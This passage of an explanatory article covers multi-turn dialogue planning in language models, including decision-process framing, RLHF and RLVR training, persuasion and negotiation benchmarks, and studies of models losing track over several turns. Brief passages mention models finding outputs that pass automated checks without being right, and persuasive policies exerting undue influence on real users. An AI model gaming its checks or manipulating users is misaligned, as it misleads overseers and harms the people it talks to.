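# Why prompting and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards fall short when language models must plan long conversations

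## What does it mean to plan a conversation?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants, customer-service bots and automated telephone callers run on such models. Much of the research on these models concerns the quality of single answers. In a conversation, each reply also changes what the user says next, and so what the model can usefully say later. Dialogue planning means choosing each reply for its effect on the whole conversation as well as for its own quality.

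Developers commonly try to get models to take more initiative in two ways. They write instructions, called prompts, that tell the model to do so, or they train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. The rewards are usually ones that a computer can check. Both methods help less than one might expect, partly because of how a model writes a reply.

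### Writing a reply and choosing a move

A language model writes from left to right. It reads the conversation so far, gives every possible next word a probability (strictly every token, which is a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

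Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, trained their simplest chatbot to maximise this quantity on replies that human supporters had written. The formula doesn't include any later turns (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply). A model can still pick up some foresight this way, since the people it imitates had some. If good supporters ask questions early, the model will tend to do the same. But it learns this habit without estimating how useful a question would be in the current conversation.

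The difference between choosing a move and wording it is clearest in bargaining. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bargaining bot with three parts. A parser reduces the other side's message to a coarse move, such as "propose 150". A manager picks the answering move, perhaps "counter with 245", and a generator puts that move into words. A polite, fluent sentence can still make a terrible counter-offer. An ordinary word-by-word model that He and colleagues tested on the same task gave in too easily.

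Liu and colleagues tested the choice of move almost in isolation. They had a small variant of the 2020 chatbot BlenderBot write each reply to fit a named strategy, such as a question, a reassurance or a suggestion. One version predicted which strategy suited the moment, and the other drew strategies at random, in the proportions that human supporters use. In 100 comparisons, human participants preferred the first version 56 times and the second 36 times, and the rest were ties. The same network wrote the replies in both, so the difference comes from which strategies the bot used and when. The model is tiny by present standards, but the test design is still sound.

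### A conversation as a decision problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a standard description for situations in which one choice shapes the next, the Markov decision process. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, apply it to conversation as follows. A conversation lasts $H$ turns. The *state* $s_h$ at turn $h$ is everything that both sides have said so far, up to the user's latest message. The *action* $y_h$ is the model's reply. The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that turns a state into a reply, and here the rule is the model itself. The user then answers, and this *transition* is partly a matter of chance: the same reply can draw different answers from different people, or from one person on different days. When the last turn is over, the whole transcript receives a single *reward* $r$. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected final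 reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r(s_{H+1}) \,\right]$$

Here $s_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation, and the average is over everything the model might say and the user might answer. The *horizon* is the number of turns over which a choice can still affect the outcome.

A second quantity, $Q(s, y)$, is the expected final reward if the model sends reply $y$ now and then continues in its usual way. Planning then means preferring replies with a high $Q$. The reward is often zero until very late in the conversation. In the sales setting that *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes, it stays zero until an outcome such as a purchase, which ends the conversation.

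Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, compare dialogue to chess, except that the players in a dialogue cannot observe the rules by which the position changes. Chess players also see the whole board, whereas much of any conversation is in the user's head. When a user says "I'll think about it", the transcript does not show that they once got stuck in a two-year contract and fear another.

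*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this hidden part in its definition of the problem. The full state includes the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotional state. The model observes only the transcript and whatever task information its role allows, so the problem is *partially observed*. The model has to act on a guess about the user, and some replies are worth sending mainly because they improve that guess.

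The simpler version, in which the transcript alone is the state, also works because a policy can only react to what it has seen. The user's hidden worries then look like randomness in the user's answers. But this version obscures why a question can be worth more than a statement.

### The caller who pitches and the caller who asks

Suppose a model phones people to offer them a service and can open the call in two ways. The numbers here are invented. If the model pitches the service immediately, a judge that scores each reply on its own rates the opening 0.8, and 20% of users eventually accept. If it first asks what worries the user about switching, the judge rates the opening only 0.6, because the question offers the user nothing yet, but 50% of users eventually accept.

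A caller who looks only one turn ahead compares 0.8 for pitching with 0.6 for asking, and so pitches. This caller wins over 20 out of 100 users, while a caller who asks wins over 50.

The extra 30 come from the hidden part of the state. Say that users have one of four worries, all equally common, and that each worry is a latent concern, a reason for resistance that the user has not stated. A pitch that addresses the user's own worry succeeds half the time, and any other pitch succeeds one time in ten. A caller who pitches blind hits the right worry in a quarter of cases:

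$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 50\% + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 10\% = 20\%$$

A caller who asks and gets an honest answer can tailor every pitch to the user, and reaches a 50% success rate. Asking doesn't sell anything by itself and could even annoy some people, but the caller would lose the advantage only if 60% of users hung up on hearing the question.

A planner that looks ahead must also give the future enough weight. *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the judge's rating is the immediate reward and the chance of acceptance is the value of what follows, the pitch scores $0.8 + 0.2\gamma$ and the question $0.6 + 0.5\gamma$. The question scores higher only when $\gamma$ exceeds two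 thirds. Below that, the planner chooses the pitch even if it correctly predicts that the question is more likely to lead to acceptance. At 0.9, the value used in the paper's experiments, the question wins by 1.05 to 0.98.

Chen and colleagues call replies that merely seem good at the moment "myopic" choices, and they illustrate the danger with an example about safety rather than sales. Their planning system, SCOPE, compares two candidate replies to a user's message, both of which an automatic safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rates as harmless. In simulated continuations, one reply is more likely to lead the user to harmful talk because it mentions vapes, a topic close to drugs in conversation. The example has the same structure as the caller's, except that the two replies tie on the immediate score. Chen and colleagues give no probabilities for this case.

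Chen and colleagues give values for another conversation, in which a user asks whether the model believes in love at first sight. A method that simulates only one step ahead gives its second-highest score (4.1, where the best is 5.0) to a reply about feeling an "emotional or physical connection". SCOPE scores such replies low because they can lead to sexual content. The two sets of scores are on different scales, and SCOPE's values are predictions from a model trained on old chat logs. Chen and colleagues concede that with real users, such phrases do not necessarily lead to harmful content.

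In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), language models played users with different personalities in five-turn conversations, and another language model judged the results. Optimising each reply separately produced replies that were acceptable on their own but made the conversation as a whole worse.

The other experiment, reported in *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, 2023), tested Google Assistant with real users in conversations about animals. A dialogue manager that had learned to plan for the whole conversation replaced one that had learned by imitation. Conversations grew 30% longer, explicit praise from users rose by 32% and explicit complaints fell by 18%. The planning version also ended 20% more of its turns in a question, and users answered "no" more often, which Cohen and Boutilier had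 expected from an assistant that takes more risks. As in the caller's case, a worse moment now was traded for a better conversation later. However, the assistant assembled its replies from ready-made facts, sounds and quizzes, so the result shows that planning can improve conversations with real people, but not how well a modern language model does it.

### How training rewards a reply

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to make it useful. One method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which made ChatGPT a usable assistant. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes its three steps. Developers first train the model on demonstrations that people have written. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score replies according to human preferences. Last, a reinforcement-learning algorithm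 adjusts the first model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Each episode in this last step consists of one prompt, one response and one score. Researchers call this setting a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull has no influence on the next.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, keeps this machinery and swaps out the judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, replaces the reward model with a function $v$ that checks whether an output is correct. Training then maximises

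$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, v(x, y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL} \,\right]$$

where the KL term measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The method suits any field in which a program or a reference answer can settle the matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal proofs, factual questions and games. It counts the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage over RLHF; what remains is the risk that a model finds outputs which pass the check without being right. Games are on the list, so nothing in the definition limits RLVR to a single turn. A program can check whether a sale took place or at what price. It has a much harder time checking whether the question in the second turn was the right one to ask.

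Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF treats each reply as a separate decision because of how developers prepare the data. Developers take a conversation of $H$ turns, treat everything before the last reply as fixed background, and train the model only on that last reply, which in effect sets $H = 1$. The caller's question then earns only its 0.6, because the acceptance it makes possible lies outside the training example. The background turns also come from some other model or person, so the model is never trained to continue from its own earlier replies. In use it has to, and it meets conversations unlike those in its training data, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

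Adding up the scores of single replies does not solve this problem. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants help with an engaging article. A model can draft a good introduction when asked, then a good list of conclusions, and score highly on both, but the parts may not fit together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction would have scored lower but led to a better article.

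The problem here lies more in the score than in the one-step algorithm that uses it. If the judge scored the caller's pitch and question by their true chances of success, 0.2 and 0.5, single-turn training would teach the model to ask the question. Wu and colleagues do roughly this by continuing the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply and scoring the reply by how things turn out. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses feedback that compares entire conversations, so it can capture effects that only appear later. Short-sightedness is therefore a convention of ordinary RLHF that developers can change, though doing so has drawbacks. These papers describe recipes published from 2023 to 2025, and companies may now train their models differently.

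Training or testing a model's ability to plan a conversation requires someone to supply the rest of the conversation. Hiring people to do this for every candidate reply would cost far too much, so researchers use a *user simulator*, a program that plays the user. Wu and colleagues define it as a function from the conversation so far to a probability distribution over the user's next message. They told a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to act as a user pursuing its own goal over the conversation. Ma and colleagues go further and keep an explicit record of what their simulated user believes, wants and intends. In the decision problem, the simulator takes the place of the transition. A model trained this way learns to plan for simulated users, who may not behave like real people.

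### Three standard test tasks

Much of the research on dialogue planning relies on the same three collections of human conversations. Paid online workers played both sides in all three. Researchers now often take only the starting situations from these collections and have the model they are testing talk to a simulated user.

**ESConv** (Liu et al., 2021) is a dataset of emotional support conversations. One worker described a real problem, such as a breakup or the loss of a job, and another, who knew nothing about the first one's state beforehand, tried to help. The supporters had been trained on a scheme with three stages (exploring the problem, comforting, suggesting action) and eight strategies. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed the training. The average intensity of distress, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. However, the researchers used improvement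 as one criterion for keeping a conversation, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of support in general.

Help-seekers also rated the supporter's messages during the conversation. The average rating was 4.03 in the first third of a conversation, when supporters mostly ask questions, and 4.44 in the last third. That fits the caller example, in which the useful question gets the lower rating, although people may also give higher ratings as they start to feel better.

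The first release had 1,053 conversations. The version now in use has 1,300, averaging 11.8 supporter messages each, according to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026). The supporters were peers with some training, and *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) warns against treating the conversations as professional or crisis counselling.

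**PersuasionForGood**, introduced in *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), contains 1,017 dialogues in which one worker tried to persuade another to donate part of their payment for the task to Save the Children. The money was real, and 54% of the people being persuaded gave something. Wang and colleagues sorted the persuaders' methods into seven kinds of appeal, such as appeals to logic, emotion or the charity's reputation, and three kinds of inquiry, such as asking whether the other person knows the charity or has children. The caller's two openings are an appeal and an inquiry.

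**CraigslistBargain**, from He and colleagues, contains 6,682 dialogues in which a buyer and a seller haggle over second-hand goods. Both see the listing price, and the buyer also has a private target at 50%, 70% or 90% of it. In one dialogue, a ten-year-old television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery, and they settle on $225 with free delivery.

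The buyer's score for that deal depends on which price counts as zero. He and colleagues put zero halfway between the buyer's target and the listing price, which gives the buyer about 0.20 out of 1. Ma and colleagues put it at the seller's target, which gives about 0.60 if that target is the listing price. Researchers design the "final reward", so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

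| Task | The model plays | What it cannot see at the start | Final reward in the tests of Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Supporter | The cause and strength of the distress | Emotional improvement and feasibility of the plan for action, each from 0 to 4; the sum divided by 8 |
| PersuasionForGood | Persuader | The other person's values and attitude to giving | 1 for a voluntary promise to donate that still stands at the end, otherwise 0 |
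| CraigslistBargain | Buyer | How far the seller will come down | The buyer's share of the gap between the two target prices; 0 without a deal |

None of these conversations is very long. They typically last about ten turns, and most of the evidence on "long" conversations comes from exchanges of about that length. The tasks also differ in whose interests the reward represents. A supporter succeeds by helping the user, while a buyer succeeds by taking money from the other side. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and Ma and colleagues warn of undue influence if such persuasive policies were used on real users.

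### Tracking and steering

Papers often use "multi-turn ability" to refer to two different skills. *Tracking* means keeping an accurate picture of the facts, corrections and changes of mood the user has revealed. *Steering* means choosing replies that move the conversation towards a goal. He et al. assigned tracking to their bot's parser and steering to its manager. Liu et al. likewise list following the user's emotional state and selecting a strategy as separate problems.

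*A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test. Memory tests such as LoCoMo, with dialogues of up to 600 turns, and LongMemEval, with 500 questions about long chat histories, require the model to find and use information that is already in the text. In tests built on the game of twenty questions, the model has no information until it asks, and a badly chosen question wastes one of the twenty. A model could do very well on the first kind of test and poorly on the second.

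Asking a question is part of steering, because the model chooses to ask it, but it helps only by improving tracking. Ma and colleagues draw this distinction in their simulator, which sorts the model's messages into those that elicit information, those that try to influence the user and those that are merely social. Questions can reveal the simulated user's beliefs, desires and intentions, but only attempts to influence can change them. With real people the distinction must be less clear, because asking about someone's worries can also give them a new one.

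The caller can fail at tracking the conversation or at steering it. One caller asks what the trouble is and hears that the user dreads a long contract, but then praises the low price. This caller steered well by asking, but did not keep track of the answer. Another caller could remember every word the user said for an hour, but pitches at once and never learns about the contract, so a better memory would not help.

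## How much worse do models do when a task unfolds over several turns?

A caller who asks what worries the user and then forgets the answer has failed at tracking. Researchers can measure this failure fairly cleanly by giving a model the same information once in a single message and once spread over a conversation, then comparing the results. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, May 2025) tested fifteen models this way and found that scores fell by 39% on average when the information came in pieces. The paper won a best-paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* page. The figures below come from the conference version (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) unless stated otherwise.

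### One snowball problem, three ways of telling it

People often send a chatbot an underspecified request, one that lacks information needed to fulfil it correctly, and add the rest as they go. To imitate this, Laban and colleagues took tasks from existing tests and cut each into pieces, which they call shards. One task is a school arithmetic problem about a boy named Jay, and its five pieces run roughly as follows:

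1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 in total.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and Jay needs five hours. A model that answers after the fourth piece will give three hours, which is correct given the first four pieces, but it has to discard that answer when the fifth arrives.

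In the FULL condition, the model receives the original problem in one message. In CONCAT, it receives the five pieces as bullet points in one message. In SHARDED, the pieces arrive over a conversation, at most one per turn. CONCAT controls for damage from the cutting and rewording, since a vital detail lost from a piece would lower the score in CONCAT as well as in SHARDED.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user in SHARDED. It has all the pieces, reveals the first, and then on each turn reveals whichever remaining piece best fits the conversation. If the model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user can respond with the fifth piece. Nobody tells the model that more information is coming. Whenever the model offers a complete answer, a program scores it, and the conversation ends once an answer is right or the pieces run out. The model's best attempt counts, so it gets several chances in SHARDED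 but only one in FULL and CONCAT. Laban and colleagues read a sample of conversations and found mistakes by the simulator or the scoring programs in fewer than 5% of them, and mistakes that hurt the model in fewer than 2%.

### Measuring good days and bad days

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same task can go well once and badly the next time. Laban and colleagues therefore ran every instruction ten times in each condition. If $S_i$ is the score of run $i$, from 0 to 100, and $N$ is the number of runs, their three measures are

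$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

For a single instruction, $\bar{P}$ is the model's average performance, the *aptitude* $A$ is its performance in good runs, and the *unreliability* $U$ is the gap between its good and bad runs. The published figures average these values over many instructions.

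The same fall in average performance can have different causes. If a model's average drops from 90 to 60 on ten problems, it might now solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve each of nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, and the tenth never. Its aptitude is still 90, but its unreliability is also 90.

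The second case also shows that the measures record moderate, scattered losses almost entirely as unreliability when a task has only right and wrong answers, as four of the six in the study do. On such a task, a drop from ten successes in ten runs to seven leaves the aptitude at 100 and raises the unreliability from 0 to 100. Models do become erratic rather than incapable, but the percentiles make the contrast look starker than the raw success rates would.

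### What fifteen models lost

The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest in the spring of 2025. The experiment used about 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools ("actions"), solving school mathematics problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising around twenty documents. With ten runs per condition, it produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

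The following averages are calculated from the scores that Laban and colleagues published for each model. Two of the fifteen models had context windows too short for the summaries.

| Task | FULL | SHARDED | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72 | 51 | 30% |
| Database | 88 | 36 | 59% |
| Actions | 90 | 51 | 44% |
| Captions | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Mathematics | 87 | 60 | 31% |
| Summaries | 22 | 14 | 36% |

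Several different averages are quoted from this study. The 39% is the share of the FULL score lost in SHARDED, calculated for each model and task and then averaged. Averaging the raw scores instead gives a fall from about 67 to 40. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 90 to 65, which does not match the full results. It is closer to what strong models scored on the four right-or-wrong tasks, where GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94 to 63. The opening figure of the 2025 version gave the average loss as 35%, which Laban and colleagues later changed to 39%.

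Every model scored lower on every task over several turns, except Cohere's Command-A, whose caption score rose from 27.7 to 27.9. Strong models lost about the same share of their performance as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its single-message performance, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%.

Rewording explains little of this, since CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers dropped any instruction whose CONCAT score in trial runs fell below 80% of its FULL score. But the 5% loss in CONCAT is still much smaller than the 39% loss in SHARDED, even though the pieces in both contain the same information.

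Aptitude fell by 16% (15% in the paper's opening figure), while unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 82 to 71 on good runs and from 68 to 24 on bad runs. The more capable models were also more consistent in single-message tests, but this advantage nearly disappeared over several turns.

Laban and colleagues tested whether models struggle only when information arrives in many small pieces. They split each of 31 instructions into versions of two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs grew from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 with just two pieces, and reached 71 with eight. The instructions were unusually complicated, since each had to yield eight pieces, so splitting a simple request in two may do less damage.

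Extra thinking did not help either. The study's two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they reply, kept 64% and 61% of their single-message performance, about the same as the other models. Reducing randomness did not help much either. The temperature setting controls how freely a model picks less likely words, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the whole task came in one message. In SHARDED conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 points even when both the model and the simulated user ran at zero. A model's output can still vary at that setting, and one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

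However, when the same two models translated a German document two sentences at a time, their scores did not fall. A model can translate each new pair of sentences without changing its earlier translations, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Multiple turns do the most harm when a late detail forces the model to revise its earlier work.

Laban and colleagues propose four causes. Models offer complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then rely too heavily on those answers. They give too much weight to the first and last turns and neglect the middle. They also write overly long replies, which introduce more assumptions. Training can reduce the loss. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li (2026) raised the score on these tasks from 62.6% to 75.1% by training a model to answer correctly and to hold back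 when it could not.

Real conversations could be harder or easier than the simulated ones. The simulated user always supplies everything the model needs, never misunderstands and never gives up in frustration, so Laban and colleagues infer, rather than measure, that their figures probably understate the problem. But real users can notice a wrong answer and say so, which the simulated user rarely did. The study covers only English text and tasks with checkable solutions, so it does not show how models do on tasks such as creative writing.

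### Users who change their minds

The users in that study only add information, but people also correct themselves and switch tasks. In July 2026, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville) tested nine newer models with simulated users who can reveal a detail, revise an earlier one, or switch to a related task. For example, a user looking for a restaurant might mention being vegan, move the search from New York to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table.

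The researchers build each conversation backwards from a problem in an existing test, which becomes the user's final request. GPT 5.1 writes the earlier turns, in which the user corrects wrong details and abandons earlier tasks. Each kind of change happens twice, so a conversation has up to seven turns. The final reply can be scored with the test's original answer key. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the model gets the request in one message and when it gets the request through such a conversation.

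| Model | Mathematics (200 problems) | Database queries (100) | Search (100) | Software repair (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
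| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

GPT 5.5 solved 198 of 200 mathematics problems when given each in one message, but only 161 through a conversation. When fixing real faults in existing software, it solved 43 of 50 problems in one message and 40 through a conversation. Chance could easily produce a difference of three problems in so small a sample, so this result does not show that GPT 5.5 repairs software less well in conversation. The search results are also noisy. GPT 5.5 scored 46 when the user only revealed details late, but 57 when the user also revised details and switched tasks, which should have been harder.

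The three scores of zero came in software repair, where a model searches through files, edits them and runs tests, and each step is a tool call. Most models were limited to 100 calls per turn. Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their calls or ran out of time. Most of their calls were for looking around, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran a program or changed a file. GPT 5.1 scored 50% when the user only revealed details and 62% when the user only revised them, but zero when the user switched tasks. Its zero therefore reflects a failure to finish within a particular limit more than an inability to repair software. The paper does not break down the zeros of Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 were allowed 200 calls because they hit the limit more readily, and DeepSeek's score did not drop. It is unclear how the three models with zeros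 would have done with 200.

### Why do nine models lose the same amount?

In mathematics, all the models lose between 16 and 22 percentage points, and seven of the nine lose between 16 and 18.5, even though the models differ widely on search, where their single-message scores run from 17 to 65. GPT 5.5 does slightly worse in mathematics than GPT 5.1, and letting GPT 5.1 reason before each reply barely changes its score (82% with reasoning, 83% without). All current models may share a weakness that greater general ability does not fix. Alternatively, some of the conversations may be faulty or ambiguous, in which case every strong model would fail on the same ones.

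Accuracy drops most where ambiguity is most likely. GPT 5.5 still gets 96% of the mathematics problems right when the user only reveals details and 97% when the user only revises them, but 87.5% when the user switches tasks twice. After a switch, the user states the new question without repeating the conditions that still hold, so the model must work out which ones those are. If GPT 5.1 made up an extra condition for the abandoned task, a careful reader might reasonably think it still applies.

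To guard against this, Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 solve each final problem with and without the invented conditions, and rejected material that changed the answer. But GPT 5.1 had also written the material, and it checked a tidy statement of the problem instead of the conversation that the models would see. As a hypothetical example, if one conversation in eight misled careful readers, strong models would lose about 12 points even if they made no mistakes of their own.

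The test clearly measures ability to some extent. GPT 5.4 nano, a small model, lost far more than the two larger models in its family, although all three scored about the same when given the task in one message. Training a small open model on such conversations also raised its score from 64% to 76%. But we can't tell from these results how much of the strongest models' loss reflects a real lack of ability. It would help to have people solve a sample of the conversations, or to check whether all nine models fail on the same ones, but the paper doesn't report either check.

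A further control shows that the changes lower the score, not the length of the conversation, at least up to seven turns. GPT 5.1 solved 87% of the mathematics problems after four turns with one change of each kind. Padding these conversations to seven turns with repetitions barely affected the score (87.5%), but seven turns with two changes of each kind lowered it to 82%.

Some of the difficulty remains even when the model no longer has to track changes to the request. In database conversations with task switches, GPT 5.5 solved 65% of the problems. It solved 75% when the researchers restated the complete current request at every turn, which left the outdated requests in the conversation history, and 80% when it received the request in a single message.

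### Suggestions that the user rejected

A user can also mention a change and then decide against it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SCOPE, studied this in autumn 2026 in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. Their test, Intent-Eval, adapts 414 of the code, database, actions and mathematics tasks from Laban's study. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the bill is $300. Partway through the conversation, the user suggests that the chef bought two bags. The right answer becomes $150 if the user then accepts the change, but stays at $300 if the user drops the idea. A fourth version of the conversation contains two harmless questions about the number of bags and no suggestion that it was different.

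The average scores of eight models were as follows.

| What the user does | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also asks two harmless questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| Suggests a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Suggests a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Models score 36 points lower when the task is spread over several turns, by far the largest drop in the table. Adding a suggestion that the user then rejects lowers scores by another 8 points, although it doesn't change the task, and the drop is about as large within a single message. Chen and colleagues examined the cases that models got right without the suggestion and wrong with it. When two further models were included, 60% of these wrong replies contained the rejected value somewhere. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to compare two people's pay. The user proposed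 raising one rate from $0.80 to $0.90 per task and then withdrew the proposal, but the model still calculated with $0.90.

Repetition makes this worse. For the four models shown in the main results, four successive suggestions that the user rejected lowered accuracy by 21 points compared with a conversation that had none. Four rounds of harmless questions lowered it by 8 points. This fits the idea that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as if it applied.

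Intent-Eval also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are newer than any model in the table from July, but none of the studies described here tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. When the user simply stated the task over several turns, the three models scored as follows, with the single-message score first.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
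|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96 → 93 | 97 → 88 | 99 → 99 |
| Mathematics | 95 → 77 | 95 → 65 | 97 → 73 |
| Database | 94 → 43 | 94 → 42 | 99 → 42 |
| Actions | 87 → 41 | 95 → 51 | 98 → 38 |

On code, models have almost stopped doing worse when a task unfolds over several turns, the problem that Laban and colleagues described. Their best model, GPT-4.1, scored only 73 on such conversations in 2025, even though they counted its best attempt and Chen and colleagues count only the last reply. But the improvement is fragile. Two harmless questions lowered Claude Sonnet 5's code score from 88 to 58, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99 to 44 when the user asked for a different function name and confirmed the change.

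The database scores raise the same suspicion as the mathematics scores from July. Five of the eight models, from four different developers, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 problems. The models may make the same mistake, such as returning columns that the user didn't ask for, or something in the conversations or the scoring may put more than half the problems out of reach. Chen and colleagues compared the conversations only with single messages in the original wording and ran no equivalent of CONCAT, so their data cannot separate the effect of rewording from the effect of dialogue. Earlier CONCAT results on largely the same database tasks were good, so it is less likely that cutting the problems into pieces damaged them. In the multi-turn tests, Chen and colleagues also limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, including hidden reasoning, so models that normally reason at length may have done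 worse than in ordinary use.

### Follow-up questions with tools

The tests so far end once the model has solved one problem, but assistants often face a series of related requests. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 mini, on 2,620 such conversations and gave them access to more than 1,800 online tools. In one conversation, a simulated user has heard that a big game is coming up and asks when it is. The model has to find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October before it can look anything up. After it answers, the user makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation.

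The best model resolved 69.6% of the individual requests but only 39.8% of the conversations in full. The second figure sounds like a collapse, but most of the difference is arithmetic. A model that resolves each request with a probability of 69.6%, independently of the others, would get all three right in

$$0.696^3 \approx 34\%$$

of conversations. The model did slightly better than that, so its failures tended to cluster in the same conversations.

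More directly, every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Gholami and colleagues limit this finding to their evaluation protocol, with good reason. The follow-ups are different requests from the first one and may be harder. The simulated user writes them in response to what the model has said, so different models face different follow-ups. A language model also judges success, and for each request it sees only that part of the conversation, so it may lack the information to recognise a good answer when a follow-up depends on something earlier. Laban and colleagues could hold the task constant and vary only how the user presented it. ToolTurns is closer to how people use assistants, but it can't isolate the effect of the extra turns.

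### Tracking without steering

All but the last of these experiments measure tracking alone. In SHARDED conversations, the user hands over the pieces whether or not the model asks for them, so a good question can at most change their order. A model that kept a correct list of everything the user had said, and worked out its answer afresh from that list each time, would do about as well as in CONCAT without ever having to lead the conversation. The users in the study by Tack and colleagues are even less responsive. For most tasks, a script fixes their messages in advance, so they would ignore any question from the model.

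ToolTurns is a partial exception, because its user holds back details such as the team's name until the model asks. But the user has a definite request from the start and wants the model to fulfil it, and the model can see from the list of available tools what kind of detail it needs. With the caller from the previous section, the model has neither a definite request to fulfil nor such a list.

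## Why do models fail to recover from an early wrong turn?

A model that answers "three hours" to the snowball problem after the fourth piece can still correct itself when the fifth arrives. By then the conversation contains every fact it needs, and the same model would probably solve the problem if it got those facts in one message. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models so often fail anyway. The model may fail to combine facts scattered over many messages. Its own earlier replies may mislead it. It may misunderstand what the user means by a new message. Or training may have given it habits that suit single questions but not conversations. Each explanation suggests a different repair, and researchers have tried all four. But a repair can work for more than one reason, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

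### Are the facts too scattered?

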